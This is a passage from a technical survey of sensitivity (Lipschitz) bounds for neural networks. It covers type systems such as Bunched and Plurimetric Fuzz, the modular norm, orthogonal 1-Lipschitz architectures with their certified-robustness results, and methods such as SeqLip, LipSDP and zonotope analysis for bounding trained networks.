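Replacing each vector and matrix with a single number shows that this bound can be exact or loose. With W₁ = 1.5, W₂ = 0.8 and both biases zero, the block maps positive x to x + 1.2x = 2.2x, so the bound of 2.2 is exact. If W₂ is −0.8 instead, the block maps positive x to −0.2x and leaves negative x unchanged, so the true sensitivity is only 1. The bound is still 2.2 because the operator norm of −0.8 is 0.8. For ten copies of this second block in a row, the product of the bounds is about 2,656, but the true sensitivity is still 1.

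### Why the original pair types fit networks badly

The signature for a matrix can come from outside the type system, but Fuzz can also derive one from the individual weights. If a program computes each output as a weighted sum and stores its vectors as ⊗ pairs, the typing rules give the largest column sum of absolute weights, which is the L1 operator norm. With & pairs, they give the largest row sum, which is the L-infinity operator norm. The original rules cannot derive the largest singular value.

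This is a serious limitation because L1 and L-infinity bounds can grow through layers that leave L2 distances unchanged. For example, a layer that rotates points in a plane by 45 degrees has sensitivity 1 in L2 but √2 in both L1 and L-infinity. In L1, the increase is visible when the layer moves the point (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71). For ten such layers, the product bound is 1 in L2 and 32 in L1 and L-infinity. But the ten rotations together amount to a quarter turn, which has sensitivity 1 in all three metrics.

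Duet has built-in types for L2 vectors, along with operations on whole vectors. This suits many algorithms, but wunder, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues (2023), in *Bunched Fuzz*, point out that it is awkward for programs that handle individual entries. Their example is

g(x, y) = f(2x, y) + f(2y, x),

where f is 1-sensitive for L2 distance. Each call to f receives the point (x, y) after a matrix of norm 2 has acted on it, so adding the sensitivities of the two calls gives 4. A better calculation puts the four arguments 2x, y, 2y and x into one vector. The matrix that produces this vector has norm √5, applying f to each half adds nothing, and addition is √2-sensitive for L2 distance. The product is √10, or about 3.16.

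### Type systems for general Lp distances

Bunched Fuzz automates this calculation. It has a pair type ⊗ₚ for every p from 1 to infinity, and the distance between two pairs is (d₁ᵖ + d₂ᵖ)^(1/p), where d₁ and d₂ are the distances between their components. Setting p to 1 gives the original ⊗, p = 2 gives Euclidean distance, and p = ∞ gives the distance of &.

Bunched Fuzz also changes contexts from lists to trees, called bunches, in which each group of variables has its own p. If a program uses a variable twice, with sensitivities r and s, in a group with parameter p, the combined sensitivity is (rᵖ + sᵖ)^(1/p). In the example above, the two uses of x have sensitivities 2√2 and √2, which combine under p = 2 to √(8 + 2) = √10.

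A larger p does not always give a better bound. Typing the residual sum x + f(x) with p = 2 gives a bound of √2 · √(1 + L²), where the factor of √2 comes from the addition. With L = 0.1, this is 1.42, whereas p = 1 gives 1.1. The best typing for a residual block therefore uses L2 distance inside each vector and the original rule of adding sensitivities for the two uses of x.

*A Linear Type System for Lp-Metric Sensitivity Analysis* (Sannier and Baillot, 2024) identifies a drawback of bunches. Programmers expect to be able to replace a variable with an expression of the same type. In Bunched Fuzz, if x is replaced with a + b in the L2 pair (x, x), the rules may no longer assign the resulting program the expected type. Running a program involves many such replacements, so a well-typed program can lose its type partway through. The bounds remain valid because wunder and colleagues prove that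 every typed program satisfies its bound.

Sannier and Baillot's system, Plurimetric Fuzz, again represents the context as a list, with a single p for the whole list. It also gives √10 for the example above. It can give looser bounds than Bunched Fuzz when a program mixes metrics, though Sannier and Baillot found no practical program where this happened.

Two further rules let a derivation change p. Moving to a smaller p leaves the sensitivities unchanged. Moving from p to a larger q multiplies them by 2^(1/p − 1/q), which is correct for two variables but too small for three or more. For example, x + y + z is 1-sensitive for L1 distance, so the published rule gives it an L2 sensitivity of √2. But raising all three variables by 1 changes the sum by 3 and moves the point (x, y, z) an L2 distance of √3, so the true L2 sensitivity is √3. The correct factor for n variables is n^(1/p − 1/q), which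 Wunder and colleagues give in their paper as part of a standard inequality between the distances.

### The cost of changing metrics

For vectors with thousands of entries, the factor from converting L-infinity distance to L2 distance can dominate the bound. Suppose hand-written code is 1-sensitive for L-infinity distance and passes 10,000 numbers to a network that is 3-sensitive for L2. If the input to the code changes by 0.01, all 10,000 numbers can change by 0.01, which is an L2 distance of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The network's output can then change by 3. The pipeline is therefore 300-sensitive from L-infinity to L2, because the change of metric multiplies the bound by 100.

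Converting a bound from L2 to L-infinity does not increase it, because the largest entry of a vector is never greater than its L2 length. Converting back multiplies the bound by 100 for a vector of 10,000 numbers, even if nothing happens between the two conversions. Designers can avoid this by using one metric throughout, or reduce the factor by proving that only a few entries can change at once. If at most 100 of the 10,000 numbers can change, the factor is 10.

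### Weights as constants and as inputs

So far the weights have been constants. Someone computes the norm of each matrix after training and writes it into the layer's signature. If the network is trained further, its norms change and the old bound no longer applies.

Sometimes the weights vary, for example during training or when engineers round them to save memory. Both w and x are then inputs to the product w · x. Raising w by 0.1 changes the product by 0.1 · x, which can be arbitrarily large, so the product has no global sensitivity bound. If w and x both stay between −1 and 1, though, the product has a local bound and is 1-sensitive in each.

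### The modular norm

In *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, Large, Liu and colleagues (2024) use local bounds of this kind to make training easier. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights, and the best step size, or learning rate, often changes with the size of the network. Their method rescales each layer's adjustment according to how much it could affect the network's output. This requires estimating how strongly the later layers amplify changes.

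The Python package Modula builds neural networks from modules, which have four attributes: the function the module computes, its sensitivity to its input, a norm that measures changes to its weights, and a "mass" that controls its share of the learning. Programmers declare these attributes for basic layers, and Modula computes them for any network built from those layers. If module g follows module f, the sensitivity of the combination is the product of their sensitivities. A change to f's weights also passes through g, so the combined norm multiplies f's norm by g's sensitivity. The norm of the whole network, called the modular norm, is the largest of the rescaled norms of its layers.

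Many of the rules match those of a sensitivity type system.

| | Sensitivity type system | Modular norm |
|---|---|---|
| g after f | multiply | multiply |
| Pair (f(x), g(x)) | add for L1; other rules for other metrics | add, with L1 distance between pairs |
| Sum f(x) + g(x) | add | add |
| Multiplication by a constant k | absolute value of k | absolute value of k |
| ReLU | 1 | 1/√2 |
| Matrix of weights | norm of the trained matrix | always 1, valid while the norm is at most 1 |
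| Changes to weights | no finite global bound | separate norm, valid for limited weights and inputs |
| If-statements and recursion | typing rules | no rules |
| Guarantee | every typed program, if its signatures are correct | only networks whose modules all satisfy their declared bounds |

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its worst-case sensitivity is 1. Large and colleagues instead chose 1/√2 because it suits vectors with a balance of positive and negative entries, and they state that it does not hold for all inputs. After ten ReLU layers, the bounds from these two values differ by a factor of 32. The smaller value may be acceptable for choosing a learning rate, but a certified radius based on it could be false.

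The entry for a weight matrix can also become wrong during training. Large and colleagues initialize the weights to satisfy the norm condition but do not enforce it afterwards, so Modula would still report a sensitivity of 1 for a layer whose norm had grown to 5.

Modula's module attributes do not include the metrics for inputs and outputs, so the package cannot detect a mismatch between two modules' metrics. Its linear layers use the root-mean-square (RMS) distance, which is the L2 distance divided by √n for a vector of n numbers. A bound on the L-infinity distance also holds for the RMS distance, but converting an RMS bound to L-infinity multiplies it by √n, which is 100 for 10,000 numbers.

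The rules are still useful for designing networks. With a 1-sensitive f, ten ordinary residual blocks have a product bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Large and colleagues instead use a weighted average. For a network of ten blocks, it is 0.9 · x + 0.1 · f(x), which has sensitivity 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. They adjust the two weights to the number of blocks, and the bound stays at 1 at any depth. In experiments with small GPT models and image classifiers, a learning rate tuned on a small network also worked well on wider and deeper ones.

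### Which checkers exist

No published work appears to have run a sensitivity type checker on a trained network, possibly because for a simple chain of layers the checker would only return the product bound, which a few lines of ordinary code can compute. Type checking is more useful when the network is part of a larger program that branches, reuses values or changes metrics.

The available checkers come from privacy research. A prototype by wunder and colleagues, based on DFuzz, implements part of Bunched Fuzz. They report checking one program with it, a version of k-means. Sannier and Baillot leave type checking for Plurimetric Fuzz as an open problem. They expect it to be much harder than for Fuzz because the formula for combining sensitivities is no longer linear. Their largest example classifies a point by a weighted vote of its neighbours, and they derive its type on paper.

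*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that is a closer match for neural networks. The program multiplies the operator norms of all the weight matrices except the last, counting each ReLU as 1. For each pair of labels, it then multiplies this product by the norm of the difference between the two labels' rows in the last matrix, which bounds how fast the gap between their scores can change. A type checker would do the same kind of calculation. The program's calculation has a formal proof of correctness, but it applies to one kind of network and not to programs in general.

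Other work connects types and networks without tracking sensitivity. *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* presents TorchLean, a library for the proof assistant Lean, and the types it shows record the shape of each array, such as a vector of two numbers. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) proposes treating robustness as a refinement type, an ordinary type with an added logical condition. The condition would be that every input within a distance ε of a chosen input gives an output within δ of the chosen input's output. Such a type describes the network's behaviour around one input, whereas a sensitivity type bounds how much the outputs can differ for every pair of inputs.

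## The case for building networks with a known bound

AlexNet's product bound is in the hundreds of thousands because ordinary training doesn't keep each layer's sensitivity small. Many researchers therefore build a limit on each layer's sensitivity into the network. If every layer is 1-sensitive, the product bound is 1 at any depth, with no further calculation. Setting the limit to 1 loses no generality, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the certified radii.

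Such a bound can also be tight. Product bounds are loose when the layers differ in which direction they stretch most. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so a chain of orthogonal matrices has a sensitivity of exactly 1, which equals the product bound.

Certification then takes a single run of the network to find the margin. Later components can use the bound too. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The set contains every label whose "misfit" score is below a threshold, so an attacker can break the guarantee by raising the true label's score. But if the scores are 1-sensitive and the attacker can move the image by at most 0.1, raising the threshold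 by 0.1 restores the guarantee. The method added almost no computation, even on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### Why one global bound can be enough

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proved that any decision boundary drawn by a function of finite sensitivity can also be drawn by a function whose global bound certifies every point to the largest possible radius. A global bound therefore need not be crude, even though a single number has to cover the steepest part of the network.

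The construction uses d(x), the distance from x to the nearest point on the boundary. The new function gives the original winning label a score of d(x) and every other label a score of 0, so the margin is d(x). We still need to show that the gap between any two scores is 1-sensitive, which involves two main cases.

If x and x′ have the same label, let a be the boundary point nearest to x′. By the triangle inequality,

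d(x) ≤ distance(x, a) ≤ distance(x, x′) + d(x′),

so d changes by at most the distance between x and x′. If they have different labels, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point a, and

d(x) + d(x′) ≤ distance(x, a) + distance(a, x′) = distance(x, x′).

The gap therefore never changes by more than the input moves, and the certified radius is d(x) divided by 1, which is the exact distance to the boundary. (The usual factor of √2 is absent because the proof bounds the gap directly instead of the whole score vector.)

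So if images with different labels are always at least 2ε apart, some function classifies them all correctly and certifies them all at radius ε. Leino notes that standard benchmarks meet this condition at much larger radii than researchers usually try to certify. The theorem doesn't show that a network of practical size can represent this function, or that training would find it.

### Three ways to keep layers 1-sensitive

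The simplest method is to penalize weight matrices that are not orthogonal. *Parseval Networks* adds a term to the training loss that grows with the squared entries of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix, and is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that with the right step size, each step on this penalty turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Only a few such steps are practical per training update, and the rest of the loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, so the layers end up only close to orthogonal. These small errors multiply across layers, so a network of 50 layers with norm 1.01 has a product bound of 1.64 rather than 1.

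A parameterization avoids this by making every reachable matrix orthogonal. Training adjusts a matrix V freely, and a fixed formula converts V into the weights W. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

P is symmetric, and multiplying it by itself gives P again because the middle factors cancel. So

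WᵀW = (I − 2P)(I − 2P) = I − 4P + 4P = I,

which is the definition of an orthogonal matrix. For example, let V be the column (1, 2). Then VᵀV = 5, and

- the first row of W is (1 − 2/5, −4/5) = (0.6, −0.8)
- the second row of W is (−4/5, 1 − 8/5) = (−0.8, −0.6).

This matrix sends (3, 1) to (1, −3), and both vectors have length √10. It reverses the direction (1, 2) and leaves the perpendicular direction (2, −1) unchanged, so it is a reflection.

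The formula gives only symmetric matrices, so a single layer can't perform a 45-degree rotation, although two reflections in a row make a rotation. For a convolution, the full matrix has to be orthogonal, not just the kernel. Lai and colleagues therefore apply a Fourier transform, which splits the convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency, and use the formula on each one. They call the resulting network BRONet.

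The third method optimizes directly on the set of orthogonal matrices. An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to W, and the sum is generally not orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies W by a small rotation, computed as the exponential of a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. In two dimensions, A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), and its exponential is a rotation by t radians.

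Computing the exact exponential takes a lot of computation, so for small steps the method uses the first terms of its series, I + A + A²/2. With t = 0.03, this approximation stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. To stop the errors building up, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

Brau and colleagues know of no such method for convolution kernels, and LipNeXt doesn't use them. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the image wraps around at its edges, a small kernel acting on one channel (one grid of numbers in a layer) preserves all L2 distances only if it has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position in each block and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts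 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, from 85.0% to 62.2%.

### What 1-sensitive layers can compute

Limiting each layer's norm can also limit what the network can compute. A ReLU network normally computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The matrix that turns x into (x, −x) has norm √2, and so does the final addition. Scaling both to norm 1 halves the output to |x|/2.

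More layers don't help. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if a network alternates matrices of L2 norm at most 1 with ReLU or similar activations, and its single output has slope 1 almost everywhere, then the network must be linear. The layers can reduce the slope but never increase it, and ReLU reduces it to zero for negative inputs. To keep a slope of 1, every ReLU that affects the output has to stay in its positive range, where it returns its input unchanged. This is a serious limitation because the distance d(x) in Leino's construction has slope 1 almost everywhere.

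Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it doesn't reduce the slope. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and it does the same job as the operation that Reed and Pierce built into Fuzz to put two numbers in order. MaxMin can produce the absolute value exactly:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
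| Multiply x by a matrix of norm 1 | (x/√2, −x/√2) |
| Apply MaxMin | (\|x\|/√2, −\|x\|/√2) |
| Subtract the second from the first and divide by √2 | \|x\| |

The last step also has norm 1. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with limited weights can approximate any single-output 1-sensitive function. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses L-infinity limits on the weights and does not directly apply to L2 limits.

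ReLU also works in a suitable residual network. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where τ is between 0 and 2 divided by the square of W's norm. With W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, which is 1-sensitive. The general typing rule for residual blocks would give 1 + 2 = 3, so a type checker would need a special signature for this layer.

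Murari and colleagues proved that, with enough width and depth, these networks can approximate any 1-sensitive function with one output on a bounded region. One output is enough to separate two classes. Their first theorem puts no explicit limit on the network's first matrix, so a designer can't guarantee the bound layer by layer. A second theorem fixes this by adding linear maps with explicit limits, and its networks need a width of only d + 3 for d inputs. For several outputs, they proved only that networks of this kind can approximate any 1-sensitive function, and the approximating networks may not be 1-sensitive.

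### Training for large margins

A 1-sensitive network with tiny margins can be certified as robust on almost no inputs, so training has to enlarge the margins as well as get the labels right. GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, does this by adding a class that means "not certified". The score of this class is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε, where ε is the target radius.

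Suppose L = 1 and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.5. For a target radius of 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 + 0.71 = 2.21, which is above 2.0, so the network abstains. For a radius of 0.25, it scores 1.85, which is below 2.0 and certifies the answer. Training treats abstaining as a wrong answer, which increases the margins. The training method is separate from GloRo's certification code, in which researchers later found flaws.

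But margins can't grow indefinitely, because if two images with different labels are a distance of 1 apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than 1. Lai and colleagues also argue statistically that 1-sensitive networks are too limited a family to give every image in a large dataset a large margin. Their "logit annealing" loss therefore gives less weight to images that already have comfortable margins. On CIFAR-100, replacing the standard loss with this one raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284.

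### Current results

The usual L2 radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 255 brightness steps. A radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 steps in one number or about 0.65 of a step in all of them. These are the results on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy means ordinary accuracy on unaltered images:

| Network | Parameters | Extra AI-generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
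|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 36/255 and a radius of 1:

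| Network | Parameters | Extra AI-generated training images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
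| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Training on more data helped about as much as using a much larger network. The largest LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as the BRONet trained with generated images, but it certifies only 0.5 percentage points more ImageNet images at radius 36/255. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

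The main objection to these networks is that they are less accurate. Ordinary networks exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, and the best LipNeXt is now fairly close on clean images, but its certified accuracy is 11 points lower even at the smallest radius. The gap is much larger on ImageNet, where ordinary networks passed 80% years ago. Training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowers the largest LipNeXt's clean accuracy by another 16 points. Supporters can reply that Leino's theorem rules out any ceiling in principle and that results are still improving. This is a good reason to continue the research, but a user who needs high accuracy on ImageNet today would have to give up a lot of it for the guarantee. Brau and colleagues also know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

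### The problem with corners

Leino's second result counts against most current designs. ReLU, MaxMin and the absolute value are piecewise linear, meaning that their graphs consist of flat pieces. Networks that combine them only with matrices are also piecewise linear, and no such network can certify every boundary that it can represent exactly.

The certified radius can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary when the boundary has corners. Suppose a two-class network computes the larger of x₁ and x₂ and answers according to its sign. At the point (1, 1) the output is 1, so the certified radius is 1, but the nearest boundary point is the corner at (0, 0), which is √2 (about 1.41) away. With 100 inputs, all equal to 1, the certified radius is still 1 while the true distance is 10. Leino proved that using the exact local sensitivity doesn't solve this problem either.

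A larger network can approximate a rounded corner with many flat pieces. In Leino's two-dimensional experiment, two hidden neurons were enough to represent the ideal boundary, but certifying nearly all the points took 200. Leino warns that training rounds the corners only where the training images require it, so certification may fail on new images.

Curved functions are a more direct solution, and Leino suggests designing activations with this in mind. LipNeXt and the ImageNet version of BRONet already contain one curved step, a pooling layer that takes the square root of a sum of squares. Leino's theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to them, although their activations are still piecewise linear.

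### Impossibility results for L-infinity distance

The L-infinity case is harder. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied networks that alternate matrices of L-infinity norm at most 1 with any 1-sensitive activation that acts on each number separately. They considered simple logical tasks, such as deciding whether any of d binary inputs is 1. Some 1-sensitive function solves this task with a certified radius of 1/2, but no network of this kind can guarantee a radius of more than 1/(2d) on every input, which is about 0.0006 for 784 inputs.

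In a single layer, the absolute weights for each output can add up to at most 1. If all d inputs matter equally, each gets a weight of at most 1/d, so changing one input from 0 to 1 moves the output by at most 1/d. The same change can move the maximum of the inputs by 1, even though the maximum is also 1-sensitive. Zhang and colleagues proved that networks built from such layers can't approximate the maximum well, however large they are. Their result covers slope-preserving activations such as the absolute value.

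The result does not limit networks that sort, because sorting finds the maximum directly, but MaxMin compares only two numbers at a time. For 784 inputs, a MaxMin network needs at least 11 layers to approximate the maximum closely, while earlier experiments had used at most four. Some logical functions need a depth proportional to the number of inputs.

Zhang and colleagues designed SortNet, in which each neuron sorts all its inputs from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, with weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ. To avoid sorting during training, they set each input to zero with probability ρ and take the maximum. For non-negative inputs, this maximum equals the weighted sum on average. With inputs 4 and 2 and ρ = 0.5, the maximum is 4 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Its average is 2.5, the same as the weighted sum 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2.

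On CIFAR-10, SortNet reached a certified robust accuracy of 56.94% at an L-infinity radius of 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255. LipNeXt's L2 results allow a rough comparison, because an L2 radius of 108/255 guarantees an L-infinity radius of 108/255 divided by √3,072, or about 1.95/255. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at that L2 radius, so the two approaches are close for small L-infinity changes, although LipNeXt was trained with generated images. Guaranteeing an L-infinity radius of 8/255 this way would take an L2 radius of about 1.74, roughly four times the largest in the CIFAR-10 table.

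## The case for analysing the whole trained network

Networks with built-in bounds need special training and lose some accuracy. Alternatively, one can train a network normally and compute a bound afterwards. The product bound is usually far too large to be useful here, so supporters of whole-network analysis want to analyse the layers together.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, explain why the layers' worst cases rarely coincide. Each matrix has one direction that it stretches most. The product bound is exact only if the ReLUs between two matrices turn the first matrix's most stretched output into the direction that the second stretches most. But a ReLU can only keep a number or set it to zero, which limits how far the ReLUs can turn a vector. If these directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than the rest, every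 ReLU layer reduces the bound by a factor of about π. For five matrices with four ReLU layers between them, the total reduction is a factor of about 97.

The SeqLip method analyses neighbouring matrices in pairs. For each pair, it searches for the on/off pattern of the ReLUs that allows the most stretching. It then multiplies the results from all the pairs.

| Network | Product bound | SeqLip |
|---|---|---|
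| 4 layers, 2 inputs | 33 | 21 |
| 10 layers, 2 inputs | 19,248 | 2,463 |
| 10-layer convolutional network for handwritten digits | 4.5 million | 820,000 |
| AlexNet | 36.2 million | 5.45 million |

The AlexNet product differs from Szegedy and colleagues' figure because the weights are different. The last two SeqLip figures are estimates, not guaranteed bounds. Wide layers have too many patterns to try, so Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy search, which returns too small a number if it misses the worst pattern. The error was at most 1% wherever they could check it.

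### Why nobody computes the exact value

For a fixed on/off pattern, a ReLU network multiplies its input by one matrix and adds a fixed vector, and the norm of the matrix is easy to compute. The network's sensitivity is the largest of these norms over all the patterns that some input produces. Twenty ReLUs have about a million patterns, and 100 have about 10³⁰.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that deciding whether a network's sensitivity is below a given number is NP-hard, even with only two matrices and one layer of ReLUs, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every network unless P = NP. Their proof encodes a problem already known to be hard, maximizing a sum of squares over a cube, in the two matrices. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) report in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* that Jordan and Dimakis later showed that even approximating the sensitivity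 well is hard. These results don't rule out good bounds for particular networks, but any fast method with a guarantee must give loose bounds for some networks.

### LipSDP: using the slopes of the activations

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduces LipSDP, a method that doesn't search through activation patterns. It uses only the fact that the slope of each activation function lies between 0 and 1. If the input of a ReLU changes by d, its output changes by some p between 0 and d, so p(d − p) ≥ 0. The product bound uses only the weaker fact that |p| ≤ |d|.

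The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes the absolute value of x, shows the difference. Its product bound is √2 × √2 = 2, but its true sensitivity is 1. Suppose x changes by d, the first ReLU's output by p and the second's by q. The slope facts are p(d − p) ≥ 0 and q(−d − q) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by p + q, and

d² − (p + q)² = 2p(d − p) + 2q(−d − q) + (d − p + q)².

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than d. This gives the exact sensitivity of 1.

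LipSDP automates the search for such proofs. It gives each neuron's slope fact a non-negative weight (here, both weights are 2). It then looks for the smallest number ρ such that

ρ × (input change)² − (output change)² − (weighted slope facts)

can't be negative for any combination of changes. The sensitivity is then at most √ρ. The condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix have no positive eigenvalue. Minimizing ρ under this kind of condition is called a semidefinite program, and standard solvers can find its global minimum.

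The slope facts still leave out information. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its sensitivity is 1. One ReLU is off whenever the other is on, but the slope facts allow both to have a slope of 1 at the same time. The sensitivity would then be 2, so LipSDP returns 2.

In the paper's main result, LipSDP's bounds on networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. LipSDP can't return a bound below that norm, so its bounds were nearly as small as it can make them using the slope facts. But the true sensitivity of a ReLU network can be lower than the norm, as in the example above, where the norm is 2 and the true sensitivity is 1. Fazlyab and colleagues treat the norm as a lower bound on the true sensitivity and therefore conclude that their bounds are almost exact, when the true sensitivity could be much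 smaller.

The original paper also had a more accurate variant, which added conditions on pairs of neurons. These conditions are invalid because they imply that if two ReLU inputs change by the same amount, so do the outputs. If one input rises from 0 to 1 and another from −2 to −1, the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0. *ECLipsE* (2024) notes that a published counterexample leaves only the variants with one weight per neuron or one per layer valid. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still cites the original lemma, so anyone who implements LipSDP from that review should leave out the conditions on pairs.

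LipSDP also needed an extension to cover MaxMin, the sorting activation common in 1-sensitive networks, because MaxMin acts on two numbers at once and so has no single slope. MaxMin can be rewritten using ReLUs, but Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* that LipSDP then fails to show even that MaxMin is 1-sensitive. Their extension handles MaxMin directly.

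### The cost, and splitting the problem by layer

For a network with one hidden layer, the per-neuron variant took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000, about 140 times as long for six times as many neurons. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) reports that the computation needed to solve such programs grows with the cube of the number of activations. At that rate, a million neurons would take more than 800 years on the same computer.

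Fazlyab and colleagues handled deeper networks by splitting them into pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. With five-layer pieces, they computed a bound for a network of 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes. However, each split reintroduces the assumption that the worst cases of the pieces on either side coincide.

*ECLipsE* splits the problem with less loss of precision. Each layer in LipSDP's large matrix interacts only with its neighbours, so the condition can be checked one layer at a time. Each step passes on a matrix that records how much a change in each direction may have grown, whereas the product bound passes on a single number.

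The three-stage pipeline from the first section shows why this helps. The first stage doubles the horizontal coordinate, the second triples the vertical one and the third halves both. If we track the two directions separately, the factors are (2, 1) after the first stage, (2, 3) after the second and (1, 1.5) at the end. The largest final factor is 1.5, which is exact, whereas the product bound is 3. A real network also has activations, and *ECLipsE* has to choose their weights layer by layer, which can give a looser bound than choosing them all together.

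ul Abdeen and colleagues prove what happens at the other extreme, when no information passes between layers. The best bound for each layer is then its operator norm, which gives the product bound again. Their own training method checks the layers' conditions only on randomly chosen subspaces, to save memory. They report much better bounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but a condition that holds on a subspace can fail in other directions, so a guarantee requires checking the full condition too.

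Despite these advances, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP-based methods as much less scalable than the product bound.

### Bounds that hold in a region

All of these bounds are global. To get a local bound, such as one for a small box around an image, researchers use the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. If the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the sensitivity inside it is at most the largest operator norm of the Jacobian there.

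Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP, presented in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), computes a network's exact Lipschitz constant within a region of inputs. As they widened their test networks, the exact constant rose only slightly, while the error of the faster methods kept growing. But LipMIP is practical only for small networks.

A faster approach is to bound every entry of the Jacobian with an interval:

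1. Pass the input box through the network to find a range for each neuron's input.
2. Give each ReLU a slope of 1 if its input is always positive, 0 if it is always negative, and the interval from 0 to 1 otherwise.
3. Multiply the weight matrices and slopes together, using interval arithmetic.
4. Replace each entry of the result with its largest possible absolute value and compute the operator norm.

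For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x between 1 and 2, the first ReLU is always on and the second is always off, so the bound is 1, which is exact. With x between −1 and 2, both slopes are uncertain, so their sum lies between 0 and 2 and the bound is 2 again.

Interval arithmetic does not track relationships between quantities. If x is between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, much as the Fuzz rules give x − x a sensitivity of 2. Zonotopes avoid this by writing quantities in terms of shared unknowns. Here x becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is between −1 and 1, and the two copies of e in x − x cancel, leaving 0. For a curved function, the analysis approximates the curve with a straight line and adds a new unknown for the error.

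Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on MNIST networks in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation*. They blended each image with white haze and bounded how fast the scores could change with the amount of haze. Zonotopes gave bounds up to 6 times smaller for a three-layer network, up to 31 times smaller for four layers and up to 216 times smaller for five. For a network of 4,106 neurons, the bounds were up to 11,850 times smaller, and the zonotope analysis took 0.58 seconds per image, compared with 0.12 for the other method.

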